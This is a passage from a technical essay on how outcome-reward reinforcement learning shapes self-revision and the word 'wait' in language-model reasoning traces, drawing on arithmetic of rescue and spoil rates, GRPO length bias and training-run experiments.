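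In the formula, a word that the model never writes has $p=0$ and cannot be reinforced, so "wait" had to occur occasionally before reward could make it common. The formula also treats each place separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters everywhere. If "wait" raises reward on hard algebra, the model may also start writing it on easy sums where it doesn't, at least until training on enough easy sums makes it less common there. With a finite number of attempts, the frequency of "wait" will also drift somewhat by chance.

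Rewarding only correct answers can even teach a model a whole procedure, at least in a toy case. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a very small network, a single-layer linear transformer, on a task of following links through a graph that it cannot solve without writing intermediate steps. The paper proves that training on the final answer alone leads the network to an algorithm that visits the graph one vertex at a time, provided the training data contain enough simple examples that need few steps. Without those examples, learning becomes infeasible. This result refutes the general claim that a reward that ignores the intermediate steps cannot teach a procedure, but the algorithm only moves forwards, so the proof does not cover going back.

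### When revising pays

Whether $Q_w$ exceeds $Q_o$ depends on what the model does after "wait". Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and revising corrects 30% of its wrong answers but makes 10% of its right answers wrong. If it always revises, it keeps $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ and gains $0.4\times0.3=0.12$, for a total of 66%. Revising adds six percentage points, so reward makes it more frequent. If revising corrected only 10% of wrong answers, the total would be $0.54+0.04=0.58$, or 58%, which is below the original 60%, and reward would make revising disappear.

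| When the model revises | Rescue rate | Spoil rate | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | n/a | n/a | 60% |
| Always | 30% | 10% | 66% |
| Always | 10% | 10% | 58% |
| After 80% of errors and 10% of right answers | 30% | 10% | 69% |
| After every error and no right answer | 30% | 10% | 72% |

The model that always revises does so out of blind habit, yet it still receives more outcome reward than a model that never revises. This is probably the most important line in the table for the dispute, because it means that rising rates of revision, even with rising accuracy, are not evidence that a model detects its errors.

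The selective model does better because it revises fewer right answers. It keeps $0.6\times(1-0.1\times0.1)=0.594$ and corrects $0.4\times0.8\times0.3=0.096$, for a total of 69%. In the earlier formula, "wait" adds 30 points after a wrong answer and subtracts 10 after a right one. If something in the network differs between the two situations and training can use it, the gradient makes "wait" more likely after wrong answers and less likely after right ones. Without a usable difference, the gradient reflects only the average, $0.4\times30-0.6\times10=+6$ points, and the model learns to revise everywhere. Reward can therefore favour blind revision, but it favours revision that tracks errors more strongly. Which one a given model learns depends on how its internal state already differs between right and wrong answers, and on how easily training can attach "wait" to that difference.

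Blind revision pays only when rescues are common enough relative to spoilings. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, the condition is

$$\frac{\text{rescue rate}}{\text{spoil rate}}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At 60% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 1.5. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) derives the same condition for questions with two possible answers, where changing a wrong answer always fixes it, and notes that at 90% accuracy the ratio has to exceed nine. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls the two quantities the recovery rate and the harm rate. It also notes that strong models start with so many right answers that a small harm rate can cancel a much larger recovery rate.

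Suppose training raises the accuracy of the model's first answers from 60% to 80% while its rescue and spoil rates stay the same. Always revising now gives $0.72+0.06=78\%$, which is worse than never revising, so reward starts to discourage it. The selective model reaches 84%. A habit of always revising that helped early in training should therefore fade on questions the model now answers well and persist on those it still often gets wrong. Selective revision at these rates raises accuracy until first answers are 96% right.

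*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that as a model keeps revising its answer to a question, its accuracy converges to the rescue rate divided by the sum of the rescue and spoil rates. With a 30% rescue rate and a 10% spoil rate, that limit is $0.3/0.4=75\%$, and it would be 50% if the rescue rate were only 10%. The derivation assumes that each round depends only on the previous answer. In a reasoning trace, the model can also draw on all its earlier work, so the rates could change from one "wait" to the next.

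Real models don't always meet the condition. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, had five models without a reasoning mode review their own answers. They made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and accuracy fell by 2.1%. The loss was larger on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%), as the arithmetic predicts. In 69.6% of the cases where an answer got worse, the main cause was that the model found a fault that wasn't there. Training on outcomes would presumably have made these models revise less, unless it also made them better at revising.

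This arithmetic is equally consistent with the monitoring account and the intention account, because a simple error detector that triggers the word "wait" would reach the same 69% as a model that had formed a plan to check its work.

### Why the traces get longer

More revision lengthens traces, and DeepSeek used the growing length of R1-Zero's traces as part of its case that the model had learned to think harder. The argument is reasonable, because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a longer trace gives it more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results. If hard problems need that, reward for right answers will favour long traces. On this explanation, the extra text is useful computation, and some of it may well be revision.

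*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found a less flattering cause in GRPO's formula. GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so each token's weight is $\hat{A}_i/|o_i|$, where $|o_i|$ is the attempt's length. If one wrong attempt in the earlier group of four has 200 tokens and another has 2,000, each token of the short one gets $-0.58/200=-0.0029$ and each token of the long one gets $-0.58/2{,}000=-0.00029$. This has the same effect as giving a wrong answer a penalty of 0.58 divided by its length, so a policy that can't find the right answer can still improve its score by writing more. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

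The paper found the same fault in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although the PPO formula doesn't contain the division. Groups that tried to repeat DeepSeek's result with PPO instead of GRPO were therefore also using a biased method.

The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, because their standard deviation is small. This division multiplies a group's weight by about 4.1 when one attempt in sixteen succeeds, but only by 2 when half do. Without it, the advantages in the group of four become 0.75 and −0.25. If a program then divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum length of 3,000 tokens, every token of a wrong attempt gets $-0.25/3{,}000$ regardless of the attempt's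 length.

The paper compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using MATH questions and a reward of 1 or 0. Response length first rose with reward under both methods. It kept rising under GRPO after reward growth slowed, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO, which also produced substantially shorter wrong answers on five test sets. The paper plots these differences but gives no token counts. In larger runs with Dr. GRPO, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.4% accuracy over the five test sets, against 38.2% for the base model with its best prompt, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 33.1% to 42.1%. The 7B model also answered 43.3% of the AIME 2024 questions correctly (13 of 30) within a limit of 3,000 tokens. So accuracy can improve greatly without answers continuing to lengthen, but the early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that some lengthening remains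 once the bias is gone.

A comparison of DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero in the same paper also suggests that the bias doesn't explain all of the growth in length. On 500 MATH questions, the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters, and the average right answer from 621 to 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should have kept right answers short. The bias explanation could still hold, because R1-Zero solves harder questions than its base model did, and those need longer answers. A tendency to write at length could also have spread from wrong answers to right ones through the shared parameters. Still, the figures fit a mixture of causes better than the bias alone.

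#### A dispute over the division by length

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that wrong answers lead to longer attempts but reject the argument based on dividing by length. They object that as an attempt gets longer, the sum over its tokens grows along with the number that divides it. This is true of the size of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Immediately after sampling, the loss from an attempt with advantage −0.58 is 0.58 at any length. But the original argument is about the push on each token, which does shrink as the attempt grows, so the objection seems to miss it.

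In their own explanation for GRPO, each attempt ends with a token that marks the end of the text. If the attempt was wrong, lowering that token's probability reduces the loss, and a model less likely to stop writes more. For PPO, they prove a result about the average loss per token. PPO commonly passes the final reward back along the trace with a factor of 0.95 per token, so only about the last $1/(1-0.95)=20$ tokens receive much of it. Averaged over $T$ tokens, a final penalty of 0.5 then gives a loss roughly proportional to $20\times0.5/T$, which is 0.05 at 200 tokens and 0.005 at 2,000. The result assumes that the second network's estimate of the coming reward changes little from one token to the next.

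Fatemi and colleagues came close to isolating this effect by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so that every attempt received a reward of −0.5. During training, the loss fell and the responses got longer. The extra computation never led to a right answer, so its usefulness can't explain the growth. They call length "a side effect of minimizing loss" and deny that it is a deliberate strategy. The test shows that responses can grow this way, but not how much of R1-Zero's growth had this cause. The tested model was distilled and already wrote long traces, and R1-Zero was trained with GRPO, under which a group of attempts that all fail provides no advantages to learn from.

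It is unclear how large the bias is in ordinary GRPO training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges it minor because right and wrong attempts contribute about equally to the gradient (in the group of four, 1.73 from the right attempt and 0.58 from each of the three wrong ones), but finds it more serious in a related method called GSPO. *R²PO* (2026) measured a small effect in the predicted direction on 100 grade-school problems. Between an early stage of GRPO training and a later one, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212. Responses can also get shorter during training, as they did in *CodeReasoner* (2025), which used GRPO to train a model to reason about code. Their length fell as the reward rose, apparently because many early responses had run past the length limit and been cut off.

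Wrong traces get a milder penalty per token when they are longer. This bias could make "wait" more common even if it doesn't improve answers, because the word delays the final answer and so lengthens the trace. Repeating a paragraph would also lengthen the trace, so the bias predicts more text but not specifically more revision. In some training runs, length does rise without any increase in reflection.

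### Thinking as an action that earns nothing

Writing "wait" brings no reward by itself and doesn't change the problem. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when reinforcement learning would lead an agent to take such an action. Their agent has an ordinary state $s$, such as its position in a maze, and a thought state $\tau$. At each step it can take an ordinary action, which may change $s$ and earn reward, or a thought action, which changes only $\tau$ and earns no reward. For a language model, the thought state is the ungraded text, and the ordinary state is the question and the answer so far.

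The proofs assume that a thought action always has the same effect on the thought state, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can reach some positive reward from anywhere. If rewards could be negative, an agent facing only penalties could think forever to put them off. Rewards are also discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, so each step of delay, including thinking, reduces the value of later reward.

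Their first result is that the best possible policy never thinks. Whatever it would do after thinking it could do at once, and collect the reward sooner. Thinking can only appear on the way to that policy. Training improves a policy by checking, in each state, whether a different next action followed by the old policy would do better. Write $v(s,\tau)$ for the reward the old policy can expect. The improvement step replaces an ordinary action with a thought action leading to $\tau'$ only if

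$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau')>v(s,\tau),$$

and only if no other ordinary action does better. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and suppose the old policy expects 0.5 if it carries on. If it would expect 0.7 after the thought, then $0.9\times0.7=0.63$, and the agent learns to think. If it would expect 0.55, the product is 0.495 and the agent learns to carry on.

Thinking helps when the policy already contains better behavior that a change of thought state would bring out. In one example, an agent has to walk right to reach a goal. Its initial policy walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch thoughts and then walk. After ten, it walks right without thinking first. Writing "Wait" in a trace could play the same role as switching thoughts if pretraining on human text had already taught the model that checking and second attempts tend to follow the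 word.

To test whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. When asked for the total directly, no model got more than 7.2% right. When the prompt also contained the partial sums, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. The right intermediate text therefore greatly raises the chance of success, but the experimenters supplied the correct partial sums up to the last addition, so the result doesn't show that the models would write such text themselves.

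The sums also show why thinking needn't disappear from language models as it does from the maze. The first result assumes that a policy can act optimally at once, but a network with limited computation per token evidently can't add five numbers in one step. The result also requires a discount below 1. Fatemi and colleagues note that language-model training commonly uses a discount of exactly 1, in which case pausing doesn't reduce the value of a later reward.

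A second experiment bears more directly on the dispute about intention. An agent in a five-by-five grid could move or output the letter A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained it to imitate a player that output A before walking to the lower right corner and B before walking to the upper left. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a task it had never seen. The agent learned this much faster when it could output letters. A trained agent output A, walked to the lower right, output B, and walked to the upper left.

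The letter governs the steps that follow, somewhat as a plan does in Bratman's account. But it does so because walking to that corner followed the letter in the imitation data, and reward then trained the agent to produce the letter at a useful moment. The proofs do not require the agent to represent its goal or to know why the thought helps. They do predict something better than a blind habit, because the comparison is made separately in each state, and an agent that could tell its states apart perfectly would think only where thinking increases its reward. Networks that generalise across similar-looking states may be less precise.

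### Expressed doubt as information

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, leave training aside and ask what a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" does within a trace. They measure the model's uncertainty about the answer $Y$, given the text $s_t$ so far, by its entropy

$$H(Y\mid s_t)=-\sum_y P(y\mid s_t)\log_2P(y\mid s_t).$$

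Uncertainty is 3 bits when eight answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain. Kim and colleagues distinguish ordinary working from expressed doubt. They assume that once a trace has gone wrong, ordinary working stops supplying information unless an obvious contradiction appears. The trace can then continue to a wrong answer with nothing to prompt a correction.

Their main assumption is that expressed doubt always helps: whenever the uncertainty is above some threshold $\eta$, a token expressing doubt lowers it by at least $\delta$. They add that the model writes such a token with probability at least $\rho$ whenever it is that uncertain. It follows that the uncertainty drops below the threshold after a limited number of tokens, on average at most

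$$\frac{H_0}{\rho\,\delta},$$

where $H_0$ is the uncertainty at the start. With 3 bits, a 2% chance of doubt at each token and a gain of 0.1 bits each time, that is 1,500 tokens. (The paper prints $H_0-\eta$ in place of $H_0$, which is slightly too small because the last step can carry the uncertainty well past the threshold.) If suitable values of $\rho$ and $\delta$ exist for every threshold, the expected uncertainty goes to zero.

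The proof is short because it assumes most of what it concludes, and its conclusion is weaker than the paper's summary, which describes convergence towards the correct answer. Falling entropy means growing confidence, and a model can become confident of a wrong answer. If it gives 99% to one wrong answer and 1% to the right one, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. To correct itself, the model would first have to become less certain, but the proof assumes that uncertainty never rises at any step. A confidently wrong trace may also already be below the threshold, where the assumption guarantees nothing. This is a weakness because the account was meant to explain smooth, confident errors.

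Kim and colleagues also claim that doubt doesn't influence later text until the model puts it into words. That can't be quite right, because if an internal sign of doubt makes "wait" more probable, it has influenced the text before any words expressed it. A more defensible claim is that writing the doubt down makes it easier for later steps to use.

The result requires neither intention nor monitoring. A model that wrote "wait" at random, at one token in fifty, would meet the condition on $\rho$ as well as one that wrote it only when in difficulty. The word's usefulness comes entirely from the effect it is assumed to have once written. Kim and colleagues offer some support for that assumption. When they inserted a short expression of doubt into failed traces, without saying what was wrong, the model reached a right answer in about 15% of cases. They also found that 800 training examples were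 enough to teach or suppress expressed doubt, and conclude that it is a "linguistic habit". By this they mean that models pick it up easily, which is compatible with models expressing doubt in response to errors.

In their measurements of four reasoning models, traces that expressed doubt without any visible sign of error were on a wrong path 24.4% of the time, according to another model that judged them. At the rescue and spoil rates imagined earlier, 100 such doubts would rescue about 7.3 answers and spoil about 7.6, so they would have almost no net effect on reward. They would increase reward only if rescuing a wrong answer were more than about three times as likely as spoiling a right one. The 24.4% does not show whether the doubts track errors, because random doubts would be justified as often as traces happened to be on a wrong path. It is evidence of monitoring only if wrong paths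 were less common where the models expressed no doubt.

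## Training records and experiments on where revision comes from

Outcome reward can make "wait" more common only in a model that already writes it occasionally, so a history of revision has to begin with base models. Within weeks of DeepSeek's report, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Sea AI Lab in Singapore tested base models from several families for *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave each model 500 MATH questions, drew eight answers to each question at each of ten sampling temperatures, and searched the resulting 40,000 answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". They left out "wait" because it can appear in rambling text without signalling reconsideration. The Qwen2.5 models used these phrases most, and Llama-3.1-8B used none of them.

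That test did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the network that became R1-Zero, so the group tested the model for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. This time they combined a list of fifteen phrases with GPT-4o-mini's judgment, because each method alone made mistakes. The phrase list flagged "increase k and check again" as self-reflection, though it was only a step in a search procedure. GPT-4o-mini flagged a solution that only moved from one candidate, 496, to the next, 492. DeepSeek-V3-Base still produced a fair amount of self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows.

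These counts are lenient, since a question counted if at least one of its eight answers contained self-reflection. They also depend on which phrases are on the list. The new list showed that Llama models frequently write "think again". It again omitted "wait", so there is no rate for that word in DeepSeek-V3-Base to compare with R1-Zero's, and the examples show only that the base model sometimes wrote it.

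Liu and colleagues sorted the revisions in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers into four types. Some confirmed a right answer, and some corrected a wrong one. Others added an error to a right answer (in their example, a spurious $x=4$ beside the correct $x=12$) or repeated without reaching any answer. They call the last two types superficial self-reflection. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflection phrases occurred in answers that ended up wrong, though hard questions could produce both the phrases and the errors. Base models therefore already make both helpful and harmful revisions, and training on outcomes can make one kind more common relative to the other without having to create either.

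### Planted errors during pretraining

Essential AI, a company in San Francisco, traced revision back to pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tests 40 checkpoints (copies of a network saved at successive stages of training) from OLMo-2, an openly released family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Each checkpoint received a question, reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the word "Wait,", and continued from there. The reasoning was a correct solution with an error planted by another model in one version of the test, and the checkpoint's own failed attempt in the other. Six sets of questions covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

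With planted errors, accuracy rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.84. One 7-billion-parameter model showed signs of the ability after training on 38 billion tokens, about 1% of the 4 trillion in its full training. When supplied with "Wait,", this checkpoint continued with "42.6 is not a whole number". All these results came before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

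The checkpoints did much worse on their own errors. The correlation between pretraining and accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.69, while the correlation between pretraining and openly acknowledging a mistake ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. The paper takes this to mean that models learn to point out their errors before they learn to correct them. But this version of the test kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong, and it discarded the correct attempts. A model that wrote "I think I got it wrong" after every "Wait," would have looked excellent at recognising its errors. Without correct attempts for comparison, the growing rate of acknowledgement can't show whether the models were detecting errors or had only learned a habit of announcing them.

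The paper also reports that models showed some ability to correct themselves in about 64.2% of "task attempts". The figure matches 154 of 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a set of questions. A pairing counted if the checkpoint corrected at least one attempt, so the figure is not the share of individual attempts that were corrected.

A further test is more informative about the word itself. On a set of grade-school problems with planted errors, Essential AI compared three conditions: no added word, "Wait,", and "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without an added word, recovery improved over pretraining. Accuracy with the plain "Wait," was close to a weighted average of the other two conditions,

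$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} \approx e\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}}+(1-e)\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{none}},$$

where $e$ is the share of answers in which the model acknowledged a mistake. (The last term counts only recoveries without such an acknowledgement.) If $e$ were 0.4 and the two accuracies were 60% and 20%, for instance, the formula would give $0.24+0.12=36\%$. When the model took the hint, a bare "Wait," helped about as much as a statement that the reasoning was wrong, and otherwise it made little difference.

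This is close to the condition in Hanna and Corrado's theory, where a thought action helps if the policy already contains better behaviour that the thought can bring out. Pretraining had apparently linked "wait" to a routine of looking for faults. But the experimenters supplied the word, so the test doesn't show whether a model would write it at a useful moment.

### Growth without a sudden discovery

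If reinforcement learning builds on routines of this kind, revision could grow gradually during training. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Logic-RL*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more frequent over the first 1,800 steps, without a jump, and some reflection was already present at step 10. Xie and colleagues conclude that there was probably no sudden "aha moment".

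They also noticed that the model often wrote "re-evaluate" but almost never "reevaluate", and suggest that it favored forms that were more common in its pretraining data. Their main run started from a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it isn't a case of zero-RL, although runs from the base model gave nearly identical reward and length curves. The gradual curves also don't show what happened in R1-Zero, where DeepSeek saw "wait" appear in bursts.

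A sudden increase in answer length, which looks like an awakening on a plot, can occur when a model has little left to gain from one part of its reward and starts gaining from another. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 if a program couldn't read the answer. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to earn the 0.1 by finishing within the length limit in the right format, and its answers got shorter. After that, it could increase its reward only by solving more puzzles, and it retried more often, so its answers got longer.

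Liu and colleagues interpret the process as turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection. Their reward and length curves fit this, but they don't report how many revisions corrected or spoiled an answer at each stage. Answer length is also a poor measure of revision. In their second run, on MATH questions, the number of reflection phrases did not rise and fall with length. Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, found across a range of base models that longer answers did not always come with more verification.

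### The history of one word

The most detailed record so far concerns the word "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, sampled answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, from 120 released or final models and many checkpoints saved during training. They treated the word as practically absent if it occurred less than once per 20,000 tokens. The table gives some of their measurements from before and after the training named in the second column.

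| Model | Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → below 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation of R1's traces, from Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8% → 89.5% | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | zero-RL on Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2% → 79.0% | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B | mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
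| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | zero-RL on the finished base | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | zero-RL on MiMo-7B-Base | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Seeded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO, after fine-tuning on 512 traces with "Wait," | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

Kou and colleagues counted 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that did not use the word. In 17 of them, the word remained almost absent while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. (That median seems to cover only those 17 runs, and including the other run gives about 41.) By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces came to write the word often, though their base models did not use it either.

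The first two rows of the table start from the same base model and reach nearly the same accuracy. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, while the distilled one wrote it more than three times per thousand tokens. Good performance on these problems evidently doesn't require the word. In Kou and colleagues' own runs from Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it, and nearly all the openers from their list that did occur were "however".

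Some of the accuracy gain in these runs comes from reinforcement learning restoring an ability that an unsuitable prompt had hidden. The same base model scores 10.8% in one row and 35.8% in another because the prompts differ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found an even larger effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 69.0% of MATH500 questions when given only the question and none when given DeepSeek's prompt. The prompt effect makes the gains less impressive but doesn't change the finding that the word remained absent.

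#### The run that did produce the word

The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times higher. Most uses were corrections at the start of a sentence, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." When Kou and colleagues sampled the model in other ways, the rate was between 0.14 and 0.37 per 1,000 tokens.

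Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic text. Nobody outside the company can check whether that text included reasoning traces. The same recipe applied to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base left the word just below the threshold, at 0.04. In their own GRPO run from the 4-billion-parameter base, the word's value rose to 0.08 and then fell to 0.03. From this single run, they can't tell whether the base or the recipe made the difference.

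At a rate of one "wait" per 434,190 tokens, a model that writes 500-token answers uses the word in about one answer in 870. Training therefore includes very few answers that could show whether the word helps, which alone could explain why most runs never learn to use it. The rarity may also make it partly a matter of chance which runs do.

#### OLMo-3 before and during reinforcement learning

OLMo-3 has a better documented history because its developers released checkpoints from each stage. "Wait" was practically absent throughout ordinary pretraining. It reached 4.03 per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, a later round of next-token prediction on selected text that included reasoning traces. The timing suggests that those traces were the source, but the comparison can't attribute the word to particular examples. The earlier checkpoints also solved almost none of the problems, so they may have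 produced little mathematical work in which "wait" could appear.

A panel of annotators read a sample of occurrences and judged 2 of 27 from before mid-training to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from after it. Mid-training brought in genuine reflection, but almost half of the later sample was not judged reflective.

During reinforcement learning in the released OLMo-3 RL-Zero run, the frequency of "wait" then rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, before falling back to about 12. The share written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" became more common. On one problem that the base model, a middle checkpoint and the last checkpoint all solved, the word occurred 10, 16 and 36 times in traces of roughly similar length. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the last checkpoint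 wrote things like "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

That last sentence is a very good example of what the habit account describes, because nothing in it is wrong and nothing changes. But it is one sentence from one trace, and when Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors, the word still followed errors more often than correct steps. The training run could have strengthened both a response to errors and a habit of using the word when nothing is wrong.

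The increase in "wait" also depended on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their model ended up writing "wait" at 0.81 times its original rate, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the released run. Adding a small penalty gave an ambiguous result. So an outcome reward doesn't necessarily make a model that already writes "wait" use the word more often.

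#### A record of a word

Kou and colleagues state that they measure the use of a word, not revision itself. The Qwen2.5 base models that lack "wait" belong to the same family in which Liu and colleagues found many uses of "recheck" and "try again". The 17 runs therefore show that training didn't create this marker, but they leave open whether it created new revision.

The runs are also much smaller than DeepSeek's. None of the models exceeds 32 billion parameters, and Kou and colleagues trained their own for only 400 steps, whereas the big rise in R1-Zero's use of "wait" came after step 8,000. A much larger model in a much longer run might learn to write "wait" without inheriting it from its base model. That isn't the most likely explanation for R1-Zero, because its base model already wrote the word. R1-Zero probably resembles OLMo-3 more than the Qwen2.5 runs.

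### Planting the word and training it away

Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use the word "Wait," and fine-tuned it on 512 short, correct traces in which sentences opened with that word. They then trained the model with GRPO, predicting that reinforcement learning would amplify the word. Instead, its frequency fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning to zero in more than 3 million tokens after 400 steps of GRPO. Over those steps, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

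Length was a confound because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so training discouraged anything that made answers longer. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at answers that finished. The word still fell to 0.0003 of its starting rate. About a fifth of all answers hit even the higher limit, so some pressure on length remained, but it can hardly explain so large a drop. The word also disappeared in a version with only 64 seed traces, where fewer answers had hit the limit to begin with.

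Another control used the same traces with "Next," in place of "Wait,". Reinforcement learning also reduced these, to 12% of their original rate. The loss of "wait" may therefore partly reflect a general loss of mannerisms added by light fine-tuning. But "wait" disappeared completely, and in the runs where it did, "Next," became almost five times as common.

This result is hard to explain on the simplest version of the habit account, which holds that "wait" spreads because it occurs in traces that reach correct answers. Every seed trace was correct and contained the word, and the model had learned to write it constantly, so its successful attempts must at first have contained it too. Training with reward still removed it. By the earlier arithmetic, reward has no average effect on the frequency of a word that makes no difference to success, so a fall this steep suggests that writing "wait"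 was making the model do worse. Perhaps the fine-tuned model had learned an opening word without a useful routine to follow it, though this is a guess. The experiment covers only one small model and one recipe, but it does show that outcome reward can remove a marker that was initially common in successful attempts.

### Teaching the behaviour before the reward

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, induced behaviours instead of inserting a word, and got the opposite result. They wanted to explain why two models of about 3 billion parameters performed so differently after the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, the Qwen model already showed more verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and working backwards from the target.

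They then fine-tuned the Llama model on a small set of traces that displayed such behaviours, a step they call priming, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The primed Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Traces padded to the same length with empty filler did not have this effect, so the improvement did not come from the extra text. When the priming traces contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning kept and strengthened backtracking and verification and let the others decline. One would expect reward to favour those two in Countdown, where a player has to try combinations and discard the failures.

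The most telling condition used traces that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers. Llama primed on these did about as well as Llama primed on correct ones, so it can't have been learning correct solutions from them. It learned a procedure, roughly to compare the result with the target and go back if they don't match, which reinforcement learning could then make effective.

Comparing the two experiments suggests that the behaviour after a marker such as "wait" matters more than the marker itself. Kou and colleagues' seed traces used "wait" only as an opener, and this habit disappeared during training. The traces used by Gandhi and colleagues went back and tried something else, and that behaviour persisted. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the experiments used different models and tasks. Confirming it would take a single study that planted the word and the behaviour separately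 in the same model.

Fine-tuning alone can also benefit from traces with more revision. *First Try Matters* (2025) built six training sets by cutting long traces off at reflections one through six and letting each continue to a coherent finish. The sets were trimmed to the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the sets with more reflections were more accurate and wrote longer answers. Those sets contained fewer traces because each trace was much longer, so the advantage didn't come from seeing more problems. However, models may learn something other than revision from the later parts of a trace, such as alternative solutions to the same problem.

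### Why plain reward could teach a model not to revise

Before R1-Zero, researchers had more trouble getting models to revise than explaining why they did. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked a model to answer a question, then to review its answer and give a second one. Without special training, the Gemini model's accuracy on MATH problems fell by about 11 percentage points on the second attempt. Rewarding correct second answers did not reliably fix this, because the model tended to learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it with little or no change.

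The earlier arithmetic of rescue and spoil rates helps to explain why. With $r$ and $s$ for those two rates, and $a$ again for the share of first answers that are right, the share of right second answers is

$$A=a(1-s)+(1-a)r.$$

Suppose that 60% of first answers are right ($a$), and that the spoil rate $s$ and the rescue rate $r$ are both 10%. Raising $a$ by one percentage point then raises final accuracy $A$ by $1-s-r=0.8$ of a point. Lowering the spoil rate by a point adds $a=0.6$, while raising the rescue rate by a point adds only $1-a=0.4$. When 80% of first answers are right, these last two gains become 0.8 and 0.2. Reward therefore most strongly favours better first answers and fewer changes. The easiest way for a model to avoid spoiling right answers is to stop changing its answers. It then loses the rescues too, but at these rates there are fewer rescues than spoiled answers.

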